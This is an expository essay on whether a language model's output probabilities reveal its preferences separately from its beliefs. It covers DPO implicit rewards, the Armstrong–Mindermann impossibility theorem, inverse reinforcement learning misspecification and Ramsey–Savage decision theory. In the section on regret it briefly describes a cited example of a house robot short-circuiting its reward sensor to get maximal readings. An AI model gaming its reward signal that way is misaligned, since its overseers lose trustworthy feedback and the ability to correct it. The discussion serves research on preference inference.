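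The medical model's probability of exactly 0.8 for Yes is compatible with a strong trained preference for either answer, given a suitable reference. If the model favours No by 5 units at β = 1, the reference odds for Yes must be 4 × exp(5), about 594 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.998. The model would then be almost certain that the patient is ill, but its preference for No would lower the probability of Yes to 0.8. If it instead favours Yes by 5 units, the reference probability must be about 0.026, so the model would consider illness unlikely but have learned to say Yes anyway.

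References of 0.998 and 0.026 may look far-fetched for a patient whose notes leave real doubt, and it's reasonable to rule them out. But that requires a view about what the notes support, which can't be inferred from the policy. The limit on the reference also has to be fairly strict to be useful. Requiring the reference to give each answer at least 5% rules out extreme preferences, but the reward gap can still be anywhere from −1.56 to 4.33, so its sign remains undetermined.

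None of this is peculiar to Boltzmann policies, since a more general theorem covers other planners.

### The theorem behind direct preference optimization

The best-known use of the implicit reward is a training method. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to simplify RLHF. Their method, DPO, leaves out the separate reward model. It keeps the standard model of human comparisons, known as the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between the two rewards matters:

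P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))))

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues replace each reward with β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Both answers follow the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, which avoids having to compute Z(x) by summing over every possible answer. The resulting formula for human choices contains only the policy and the reference model, so developers can train the policy directly to make the recorded choices likely.

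The subtitle of the paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and it includes a uniqueness proof, so a reader could easily conclude that a language model contains one definite reward. The theorem is more limited than that. It begins by calling two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt:

r(x,y) − r′(x,y) = f(x)

Equivalent rewards predict the same human choices (Lemma 1) and have the same optimal policy (Lemma 2). If the reference model gives every answer some probability and β > 0 is fixed, then every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π (Theorem 1), and only one (Proposition 1).

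Subtracting β log Z(x) from any other member of the class gives that member. For example, suppose the reward is 0.981 for Yes and 0 for No, the reference probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and β = 1. Then Z is 0.6 × 2.667 + 0.4 = 2, and subtracting log Z = 0.693 from each reward gives 0.288 for Yes and −0.693 for No, as in the table.

To prove uniqueness, suppose two equivalent rewards both have the required form, one with policy π and the other with π′. The rewards differ by f(x), so π′ must equal π exp(f(x)/β). Both policies sum to 1 over all answers, so exp(f(x)/β) is 1. Then f(x) is zero, and the two rewards are the same.

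Every step uses the same π_ref and β. With those fixed, policies and reward classes correspond one to one, but changing the reference changes the pairing. The reward that favours Yes by 0.981 corresponds to the 0.8 policy when the reference is 0.6, but to a policy that says Yes with probability 0.96 when the reference is 0.9. The four rows of the table therefore contain four different reward classes for one policy, and the proposition holds in each row.

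Human comparisons carry information about the reward, but they can't make up for a missing reference. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) rewrites the quantity inside the DPO loss as the policy's log-ratio between the two answers plus an offset that depends only on the reference. If the policy's and the reference's log-odds rise by the same amount, the loss doesn't change. In the example, if raters chose Yes over No 73% of the time, the probability of Yes could have moved from 0.6 in the reference to 0.8 in the policy, or equally well from 0.9 to 0.96.

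The four references imply different raters for the same 0.8 policy. At β = 1, the raters would have preferred Yes in 80%, 73%, 50% and 31% of comparisons, respectively. Someone who had the actual comparisons, and knew that training had reached its optimum at that β, could tell these cases apart. But that evidence is about how the model was made, and the model's outputs don't contain it.

Different references can rank the same answers differently in real training runs. *SimPO* (2024) reports that after DPO training, the implicit reward and the model's own average log-likelihood ranked two answers the same way for only about half of the training examples. SimPO therefore drops the reference and uses the average log-likelihood per token, multiplied by a constant, as the reward. This saves memory and removes the mismatch between the reward in training and the probabilities that later generate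 text. These are good engineering reasons to prefer that reward, but they don't show which reward, if either, describes what the model favours.

The sign of a single implicit reward is not enough to tell whether training taught the model to like or dislike an answer. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that a model identical to its reference has, by definition, an implicit reward of zero for everything. Averaged over the reference's own outputs, the implicit reward is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. In the second row of the table, the rewards average −0.105 over the reference's answers and 0.092 over the policy's. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues followed these rewards during DPO training and found that the rewards of the preferred answers fell below zero if the model had first been fine-tuned on example answers.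 This fall was to be expected because the preferred answers were close to what the reference would write, so it does not mean that training had taught the model to dislike them. Training increased the margin between preferred and rejected answers.

### Adding the two parts together

If the objective treated belief and preference differently, the training procedure might at least keep them apart while it ran. It doesn't need to. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, combine them before training starts, in one modified reward:

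R(s,a) = r(s,a)/β + log π_ref(a|s)

As before, s is the text so far and a is the next token. The objective with the KL penalty then becomes β times the average, over texts the policy generates, of the sum of R(s,a) − log π(a|s) along each text. This objective has an entropy bonus and a different reward, R. The reference model no longer appears as a separate term, and the optimal policy is unchanged.

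In the medical example, every row of the table gives the same modified reward, −0.223 for Yes and −1.609 for No, which are the log-probabilities of the two answers. In the second row, for instance, log 0.6 + 0.288 = −0.223. An optimiser that receives only these two numbers can arrive at 0.8 for Yes, but it cannot identify which row they came from.

Yuan and colleagues built an algorithm on this form, using the model's logits as Q-values. On six sets of mathematics problems, it scored an average of 1.3 percentage points higher than GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The program still computes the reward and the reference probabilities separately, so the developers know the division, but the division doesn't affect the result.

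The same addition can happen while a model is running. Many commercial services let a customer add a fixed number to the logit of a chosen token. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) uses this control to approximate the optimum of the KL-penalised objective without retraining. The paper shows that the ideal correction at each step is an amount to add to the original model's logits. Suppose a hospital uses a model that gives Yes a probability of 0.6 and adds 0.981 to the logit for Yes. Its doctors see 0.8, just as they would if the hospital had added nothing to a model that already gave 0.8.

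Cohen and colleagues also use a reward whose optimal policy can be described as the result of either a preference or a belief update. The reward is 0 for a correct answer and minus infinity for a wrong one. Exponentiated, these become 1 and 0 at any β, so the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled. A very strong preference for correct answers would produce this distribution. Bayes' rule gives the same distribution, by the same calculation, to someone who starts with the reference distribution and learns that the answer is correct.

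### Comparing rewards across prompts

Even someone who knows the reference and β can't compare implicit rewards between prompts, because each prompt has its own constant. The constant stands for something real. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) writes it as the soft value of the prompt,

V(x) = β log E_q[ exp(r(x,y)/β) ]

where E_q is the average over answers drawn from the reference. V(x) is larger when the reference already does well on the prompt. The implicit reward is the actual reward minus V(x), so it measures how much better an answer is than the reference's usual performance on that prompt.

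A model is tuned on two mathematics problems with β = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reference model solves the easy problem 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. At the optimum, the tuned model solves them about 96% and 23% of the time.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value V(x) | 0.935 | 0.159 |
| Implicit reward, correct answer | 0.065 | 0.841 |
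| Implicit reward, wrong answer | −0.935 | −0.159 |

Training gave both correct answers the same reward, yet the implicit reward for the hard one is thirteen times as large. Ranking answers from different prompts by implicit reward would therefore wrongly suggest that the model has a much stronger preference for solving hard problems. The gap in implicit reward between correct and wrong answers is 1 in both columns, so differences within a prompt can be compared between prompts, but only if the reference is right for both. If the reference had given the correct answer to the hard problem a probability of 20%, the same tuned policy would imply a gap of only 0.19 for that problem.

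Collecting more human judgements of the usual kind doesn't recover V(x), because raters compare two answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that, under the Bradley–Terry model, such comparisons determine the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. DPO's normalisation sets V(x) to zero for every prompt by convention. This is harmless for training, which uses only reward differences within a prompt. As a claim about the model's preferences, it would mean that every prompt is equally good for the model to receive. The policy contains no evidence for or against that claim, because the model doesn't choose its prompts.

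If the actual reward is known, V(x) is easy to estimate by sampling answers from the reference, averaging their exponentiated rewards and taking β times the logarithm. Knowing the actual reward of one answer to each prompt would also be enough to find V(x), because the implicit and actual rewards differ by the same V(x) for every answer to a prompt.

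## The no-free-lunch result for planner and reward

The splits so far all assume that the model turns rewards into probabilities by a softmax rule with a positive temperature, so only the reference, the temperature and the reward are unknown. An observer who doesn't know the rule can explain the same probabilities in far more ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this wider problem for people, whose actions depend on their biases and mistakes as well as their aims. They prove that behaviour alone can't rule out any account of what an agent wants. They also argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't eliminate absurd answers.

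### Planners and compatible pairs

In their setting, an agent moves between states by taking actions. A reward R gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1, and a deterministic policy π picks one action for each state. A planner p maps each possible reward to the policy the agent would follow if it had that reward. The planner therefore covers everything that determines how the agent acts on its reward, including its beliefs, its skill at thinking ahead, its biases and its errors.

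A planner p and a reward R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, so any remaining doubt about the planner and reward can't come from a lack of data.

Their Theorem 1 has two parts. First, for every policy π and every reward, some planner turns that reward into π. A planner that returns π whatever reward it receives is enough to prove this. Second, for every planner capable of producing π, some reward makes it do so, which follows from the meaning of "capable". The proofs are trivial, as they say, but the first part means that no reward can ever conflict with the evidence.

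Suppose the medical model always answers Yes, and the only possible rewards are one that favours Yes and one that favours No. There are then four planners. The first gives the answer that the reward favours, the second gives the opposite answer, the third always answers Yes and the fourth always answers No. Four of the eight planner-reward pairs produce Yes: the first planner with the reward that favours Yes, the second with the reward that favours No, and the third with either reward. Each reward appears in two of these four pairs, so an observer who gives all the planners equal weight learns nothing from the model's answers about which reward it has.

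Suppose the observer gives the obedient planner a weight of 90%, the contrary one 2% and the two fixed ones 4% each. The answer Yes then has a probability of 0.94 if the model prefers Yes and 0.06 if it prefers No. An observer who starts from even odds and sees the answer Yes ends up 94% confident that the model prefers Yes. But that confidence depends on the planner weights, which the observer did not get from the model's answers. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is without a further premise.

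### How costly a wrong guess can be

A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns on average than the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a study of agents that receive false reward signals. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward and any corruption of it are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

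Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof pairs each world with another in which a state worth r is worth 1 − r instead. The corruption also differs, so that the robot's readings are the same in both worlds. The robot therefore behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step.

Suppose an agent must choose once between Yes and No, where one answer is worth 1 and the other 0, but it doesn't know which. The worst-case regret is 1 if it always answers Yes, 0.8 if it answers Yes with probability 0.8, and 0.5 if it tosses a coin, which is the lowest possible and half the maximum. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the same one-half in an example where the agent can do no better than alternate between two states.

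An observer who can't rule out any reward is in the robot's position, so the bound also applies to anyone building an assistant to serve the inferred reward. The bound describes a worst case, and the proof doesn't show that this case is likely. But an assistant that inferred the negative of the true reward and optimised hard for it would do worse than one that chose at random, because the best policy for a reward is the worst one for its negative.

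### Why more environments do not help

Some ambiguities about an agent's reward are harmless, such as an added constant. Others disappear when an observer watches an optimal agent in enough different environments, because a wrong reward that fits the agent's behaviour in one environment will fail in another. This works only if the observer knows that the agent is optimal, or at least how it falls short.

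*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) restates the impossibility with the environment w as a second input to the planner. The observer sees the behaviour D(w, r\*) that the true planner D produces from the true reward r\* in every environment w. A planner that ignores the reward and returns D(w, r\*) in each environment produces the same behaviour. Paired with that planner, any other reward r′ fits all the observations, however many environments they cover.

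Shah and colleagues show that the reward remains ambiguous even if we exclude lookup-table planners by assuming that real agents plan in much the same way from one environment to the next. An agent that is optimal for r\* takes the same actions everywhere as one that always minimises −r\*, and both use a single method throughout. Suppose a prompt describes a missed diagnosis as more harmful and the medical model answers Yes more often. Its reward may penalise missed diagnoses while its planner maximises reward, or its reward may favour them while its planner minimises reward. New environments provide information about the reward only after the observer has excluded planners that consistently minimise it.

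### The simplest explanations include absurd ones

Scientists face a similar problem whenever they fit a curve to data, because infinitely many curves pass through the same points. They usually escape it by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the object. They then exhibit three compatible pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

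- the indifferent planner, which returns π for every reward, with a reward of zero for everything;
- the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for all others;
- the anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

On the first two accounts the agent never makes a mistake, and on the third it makes the worst possible mistake at every step.

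These degenerate pairs are about as short as a compatible pair can be. In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy π, so the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each degenerate pair is that program plus a few instructions, such as "attach a reward of zero".

To make "a few" precise, Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations, including applying a planner to a reward, turning a policy into a reward for following it, and negating both halves of a pair. Combinations of these convert any compatible pair into each of the degenerate ones. A programming language is c-reasonable if none of the conversions, including the double negation, can lengthen a pair's shortest program by more than c bits. Proposition 7 follows because converting the simplest compatible pair in such a language adds at most c bits, so all three degenerate pairs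 lie within c bits of the minimum.

Proposition 8 concerns planner-reward pairs that look sensible except for their sign. If (p, R) is compatible with a policy, then so is (−p, −R), because the planner −p treats every reward as p would treat its negative, and the two minus signs cancel. Converting either pair into the other takes at most c bits, so their complexities differ by at most c bits.

A difference of c bits can still matter. The standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each additional bit, so a 20-bit difference changes the weight by a factor of about a million. Proposition 8 therefore doesn't show that simplicity gives a reward and its negative equal weight. It also doesn't show which gets more, and there is little reason to expect it to be the true one, since a program that maximises a quantity is about as long as one that minimises it.

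### Conjecture 9

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate pairs, which would make the degenerate pairs a more serious problem. They call a pair reasonable if it matches human judgements about when people act rationally, and Conjecture 9 is that such a pair is well above the minimum complexity. They argue for the conjecture but do not prove it, explaining that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the original problem.

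Part of the argument is that human irrationality is very detailed. In one experiment, people were willing to pay different amounts for goods after thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full planner has to include the size of every such bias in every situation.

That alone would not be enough, because the policy contains the same behaviour. The reasonable pair must require information that the policy doesn't contain, and the paper's evidence for this is that people disagree about how to interpret behaviour. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In a study of a famous puzzle about risky choices, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If different people find different decompositions of the same policy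 reasonable, the policy can't determine which one to choose.

This supports the conjecture, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. Picking one out of a thousand candidate decompositions takes only about 10 bits, provided a short program can list the candidates. The gap is large only if judges differ independently on many points, or if no short program can generate reasonable candidates. In support of the second possibility, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that philosophers and economists have searched for such a procedure for a very long time without success. They rightly call this an indication and not a proof.

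### Complexity depends on the programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the language. Somebody could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true planner and reward and every other pair takes an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this objection themselves. For any two languages, the complexities of an object differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They also acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

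Their reply is to require that the language be c-reasonable for some intuitively small c. Ordinary languages can express all six basic operations briefly. Finding the highest-scoring action, for example, takes a loop and a comparison. The requirement works even against a language that abbreviates the true pair to 0. If that language can still express the basic operations briefly, a program can build the degenerate pairs from the true one, so they are at most c bits longer than that one character. To make the degenerate pairs much longer, the language would have to make it hard to apply a planner to a reward or to write down a zero, and such a language has the answer built in.

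Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy pair, since comparing the rewards of all the actions means running the policy once for each of them. But the indifferent planner with zero reward runs as fast as the policy, so it stays near the minimum complexity. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann respond that one can use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest, and so divide the complexity in any proportion.

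### The same pairs as softmax policies

The softmax versions below extend Armstrong and Mindermann's argument to language models, which they do not discuss. The planners multiply a reference distribution q by exp(r/β) and rescale, as in KL-penalised fine-tuning, except that β can be negative as well as positive. Each degenerate pair then has a counterpart for the model that answers Yes with probability 0.8.

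| Pair in the paper | Reference | Temperature | Reward | Yes and No, for β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | π | any | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Greedy planner, reward for following π | uniform | β | β log π | −0.223 and −1.609 |
| Anti-greedy planner, negated reward | uniform | −β | −β log π | 0.223 and 1.609 |

In the first row, everything counts as belief, and in the second, everything counts as preference. In the third, No has the higher reward, but the model answers Yes more often because a negative temperature makes it favour the answer with the lower reward.

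The first counterpart is not exact, because any non-constant reward changes the output of a softmax planner with q = π, while no reward changes the indifferent planner's output. At β = 1, for example, a reward of 1 for No would reduce the softmax planner's probability of Yes from 0.8 to about 0.60. The softmax planner becomes indifferent only as the temperature goes to infinity.

The sign flip works for any reference. For example, with a reference probability of 0.6 for Yes, the policy corresponds to a reward gap of 0.981 in favour of Yes at β = 1, or to the same gap in favour of No at β = −1. The outputs fit both signs equally well, so knowing the reference shows which answer the model favours only if the temperature is positive. Developers who tuned the model know that they used a positive one.

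The paper's policies are deterministic, whereas a language model's policy gives each answer a probability. The first half of Theorem 1 still holds, since a planner can return a probability distribution instead of a single action. The greedy pair has to change, because a planner that always takes the best action can't produce probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and there is no single chosen answer to give a reward of 1. The softmax planner with the log-probability as its reward can replace it. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention treating the policy as pseudo-random. The state then includes the random number that the sampling program draws, and the model answers Yes for 80% of those numbers. This leaves the greedy pair unchanged, but its reward is strange because it favours Yes or No depending on the draw.

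Because the model answers Yes with probability 0.8 rather than always, an observer who has chosen a planner can infer both the direction of its preference and the strength relative to the temperature. If the model always answered Yes, the observer could infer at most the direction.

### Belief is one part of the planner

The planner contains biases and errors as well as beliefs, so separating it from the reward is not enough to separate belief from preference. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that the patient is ill, but a bias makes it act as if the odds were 8/3 times as high. Its odds of 1.5 to 1 become 4 to 1, so in every decision it behaves like an unbiased agent with a credence of 0.8. The two agents would follow the same policy under every reward, so they have the same planner in the sense of Theorem 1. Even an observer who identified the true planner and the true reward would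 not know whether the agent's credence was 0.6 or 0.8.

Different combinations of beliefs and preferences can also explain the same action by a fully rational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, so the players show their cards and the better hand takes the money. She may want to win and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Calling is rational under both explanations, even though they give her opposite beliefs and preferences.

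If Alice were a computer program, her code might show what she believes and wants. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it was below one half. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. An observer of a neural network would first have to establish what its internal numbers represent, because they have no names.

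### Does a known training recipe help?

Conjecture 9 is about people, but a language model differs from a person in that its developers know how it was produced. If they kept the data, the code, the reward and the random seeds, a program that repeated the training would produce the model's policy. It would also produce the reference model and the reward along the way, and a few more instructions would print them as a pair. If no much shorter program produces the policy, this pair's complexity is close to the minimum, and the counterpart of Conjecture 9 for language models is false.

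A language model's training procedure is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since it takes in a reward and returns a policy. Developers could run it with a different reward and see what policy it returns, which nobody can do with a person.

However, a short true pair makes the degenerate pairs short as well. The same program can run to the end, discard everything but the final policy and attach a reward of zero. This conversion, the one behind Proposition 7, adds at most c bits, so simplicity gives the true pair at most a small advantage in length. If c is 30 bits, that could still be a factor of about a billion in prior weight. But the degenerate pair could also be shorter, because its program doesn't need to track which intermediate results were the reference and the reward. Which pair is shorter depends on the programming language, so simplicity is a poor basis for choosing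 between them. Developers know that the true pair is what happened, which is a much better reason to prefer it.

Even then, the reward in the recipe is the one the developers used to score answers. The length of a program does not show whether the finished model has that reward as its own preference.

### Adding assumptions about the planner

People constantly infer one another's aims, and they often agree about what those aims are. Since the theorem applies to these inferences too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. These "normative assumptions" concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The practical question is how few of them are enough to infer someone's aims.

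One approach is to allow only certain kinds of agent, as *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did before the impossibility result appeared. Its agents choose actions with probability proportional to exp(α × expected utility), where α is never negative. Each agent calculates expected utility from its own beliefs, which may be false, and some agents also overvalue immediate rewards. Given a few actions, a program works out which combinations of beliefs, utilities and biases would make those actions likely.

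In one example, an agent takes a long route to a vegetarian café and passes a closed noodle shop. It may have wanted to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route, or it may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. If the agent was confident that the shop was open, it must have valued noodles highly. If it wasn't confident, its behaviour doesn't show how much it likes noodles. The method gives each explanation a probability, so it doesn't commit to a single split between belief and preference when the actions don't support one.

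In another example, the agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café and had twice given in to temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same choices, 54% agreed, which is too close to an even split to provide much evidence. Evans and colleagues judge their method by whether it agrees with people, so human normative assumptions enter both the list of permitted agents and the test. The sign-flipped pair never comes up because the list has no agents that systematically pursue the opposite of what they want.

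Shah and colleagues tried to make fewer assumptions by learning the planner from data. They simulated twelve kinds of agent, with various biases and levels of noise, seeking rewards on small grids, and trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned. To distinguish a reward from its negative, they either started the network as an optimal planner, assuming the agents were nearly optimal, or revealed the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 examples to constrain what could be inferred about the rest. The table shows what share of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

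| Treatment of the planner | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with some true rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, with neither aid | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Shah and colleagues tested how well each version predicted an agent's moves on new grids that had the same rewards but different walls. For the optimal agent, the version with neither aid predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner. The more accurate version had learned almost nothing about the agent's reward, so accurate prediction is not evidence that an observer has found the right split.

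Learning also has a drawback. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm, the share for the optimal agent rose to 98.1%, from about 87% for the network trained with known rewards. For a noisy version of the same agent, the exact algorithm reached only 8.7%, because it assumed the wrong planner.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of how an agent plans will ever be perfect, so it matters how much error in that model reward inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for the standard models. Inference tolerates no error when the observer assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal. It tolerates more when the observer assumes a Boltzmann planner, since the inferred reward will have the right optimal policies as long as the real agent gives every action some probability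 and the truly best action the most.

To rank all policies correctly, and not just identify the best, the Boltzmann observer can be wrong only about the size of the temperature, which must still be positive. The same restriction applies to the soft Q-value model for single tokens. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both results for the Boltzmann planner at greater length.

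A Boltzmann observer with the wrong reference model can infer the wrong preference. With the earlier reference probability of 0.9 for Yes, the medical model's reward favours No, although the model answers Yes 80% of the time. The answer its reward favours is not its most frequent one, which breaks the condition in the first result. An observer who assumes a uniform reference will wrongly conclude that the model prefers Yes.

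In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, or in the observer's model of how actions change the world, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. In their earlier paper, they had presumed that small errors in either would have small effects.

Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. If an agent discounts by 0.95 per step, shaping with that factor never changes its policy, even if the potential at some state is 1,000. For an observer who uses 0.96, the shaping no longer cancels, which leaves a spurious reward or penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for entering that state.

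Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward, for any planner that responds continuously to rewards. For example, a Boltzmann agent that barely favours Yes might choose it with probability 0.50025, and one that barely favours No might choose Yes with probability 0.49975. Under their measure of distance, which ignores the strength of a preference, these opposite preferences are as far apart as possible even though the policies are almost the same. They accept that other measures might give milder results. In the medical example, the probability of 0.8 is far from the point where the preference reverses, so with a fixed reference and temperature, no small measurement error would change the preferred answer. For a language model whose exact probabilities are available, the danger is therefore a wrong assumption about the planner rather than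 an error in the data.

### Language models as a source of normative assumptions

The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether the impossibility result mattered in practice. He argued that when the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, it would be ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but replied that he had tried to lose at chess to his own young daughter and had sometimes failed. Context, such as the prize money and the opponent, distinguishes the two cases, but an observer must already know what such things mean to people.

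Armstrong then proposed that language models could supply this knowledge, because they were trained on many descriptions of people's aims. He gave GPT-3, an early model, two scenarios in which Kasparov made a weak move, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. In one, the opponent was Deep Blue, with $700,000 at stake, and the answer was that he definitely did. In the other, the opponent was a daughter he wanted to encourage, and the answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoyment. Two prompts to one model only illustrate the idea, but it doesn't depend on GPT-3's particular abilities, and later models are much more capable.

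The proposal is compatible with the theorem because text contains people's judgements about motives as well as records of their behaviour, so a model trained on it has information that the theorem's observer lacks. Armstrong says the proposal is limited by whether the words in a model's answer refer to the right things in the world, and whether concepts such as human flourishing extend sensibly to situations nobody has described.

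This method is also harder to apply to a language model than to a person. The assumptions in human text are about humans, who mostly want to win when the stakes are high and mostly say what they think when they have no reason to lie. It is an open question whether these assumptions hold for a system whose behavior comes from next-token prediction and reward training. If the judge is itself a tuned model, the probability it gives to "the medical model believes the patient is ill" is as ambiguous as the medical model's own 0.8.

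## When choices determine probability and utility in decision theory

Economists and philosophers have proved theorems in which an agent's choices determine both what it believes and what it wants. The philosopher Frank Ramsey outlined the first in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known one in 1954. The theorems require the agent to have preferences over a huge range of acts, and most of them assume that a prize is worth the same to the agent whatever turns out to be true. They also treat belief as a credence about the world, which the agent uses to work out what each act is worth. Such a credence enters a policy differently from a prior over outputs.

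### Credence inside an expected utility

Suppose the value of answering Yes depends on whether the patient is ill. Write u(a,θ) for the utility of answer a when the world is in state θ. The expected utility of an answer is the average of these utilities, weighted by the agent's credences:

EU(a|x) = Σ_θ p(θ|x) u(a,θ)

An expected-utility softmax is a Boltzmann policy at temperature β whose rewards are expected utilities. Helzner (2026) uses this rule in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* to measure how closely the choices of agents, including language models, follow expected utility.

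In the medical example, let p be the credence that the patient is ill. Let g_ill be the amount by which Yes is better than No if the patient is ill, and g_well the corresponding amount if the patient is well, which is normally negative. These two numbers are the stakes, and the rule becomes

log( π(Yes|x) / π(No|x) ) = [ p g_ill + (1 − p) g_well ] / β

With a prior over outputs, the log-odds of the belief part add to a reward gap, but here the credence multiplies the stakes. The two forms can therefore imply different beliefs for the same policy, even when the preference part treats the two answers alike. The table shows this for the policy that answers Yes with probability 0.8, at β = 1.

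| How belief enters | Preference part | Belief part |
|---|---|---|
| Prior over outputs | No reward difference | 0.8 for the word Yes |
| Credence | Right answer beats wrong answer by 2 | 0.847 that the patient is ill |
| Credence | Right answer beats wrong answer by 5 | 0.639 that the patient is ill |

If a right answer has only 1 more unit of utility than a wrong one, no credence in illness makes the probability of Yes 0.8. Even an agent certain of illness would say Yes only 73% of the time, because an agent following a softmax policy often makes mistakes that lose little utility. A prior over outputs that was certain of Yes would make the policy always answer Yes, however small the difference in utility.

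### How Ramsey measured belief

Ramsey's method in *Truth and Probability* begins with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose the agent prefers tea to coffee, but is indifferent between "tea if heads, coffee if tails" and "coffee if heads, tea if tails". If the agent thought one side more likely, it would prefer the gamble that gives tea on that side. Its indifference shows that its credence in heads is one half.

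We can then use the coin to measure utility. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so we can give coffee a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between a prize and a coin toss for tea or coffee, that prize has a utility of 0.5. If the agent is indifferent between another prize and a toss for tea or the first prize, the new prize has a utility of 0.75. Repeating this process makes the scale as fine as needed.

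Once the agent's utilities are known, one indifference between a sure prize and a gamble determines its credence in any other proposition. Suppose tea has utility 1 and coffee has utility 0, and the agent is indifferent between a sure prize with utility 0.6 and a gamble that gives tea if the patient is ill and coffee otherwise. If p is the agent's credence that the patient is ill, then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.6, so p = 0.6.

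This calculation assumes that tea is worth the same whether or not the patient is ill. Ramsey saw this problem and defined each prize to include the truth or falsity of the proposition, so the prizes are "tea and the patient is ill" and "coffee and the patient is well". But measuring the utility of those prizes with the coin requires the agent to rank gambles in which the coin toss determines whether the patient is ill.

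### Savage, and Anscombe and Aumann

Savage did not use a special coin in *The Foundations of Statistics*. He defined an act as any assignment of outcomes to states, and his agent ranks all such acts, including bizarre ones and constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state.

His axioms require the agent to rank all acts consistently. When comparing two acts, it must ignore any states in which they have the same outcome, and if it prefers one outcome to another in one state, it must do so in every state. The observer then offers the same prize on different events. If the agent would rather bet on the patient being ill than on a red card coming up, with £100 as the prize for either, it treats the illness as more probable. This order must stay the same when the prize changes.

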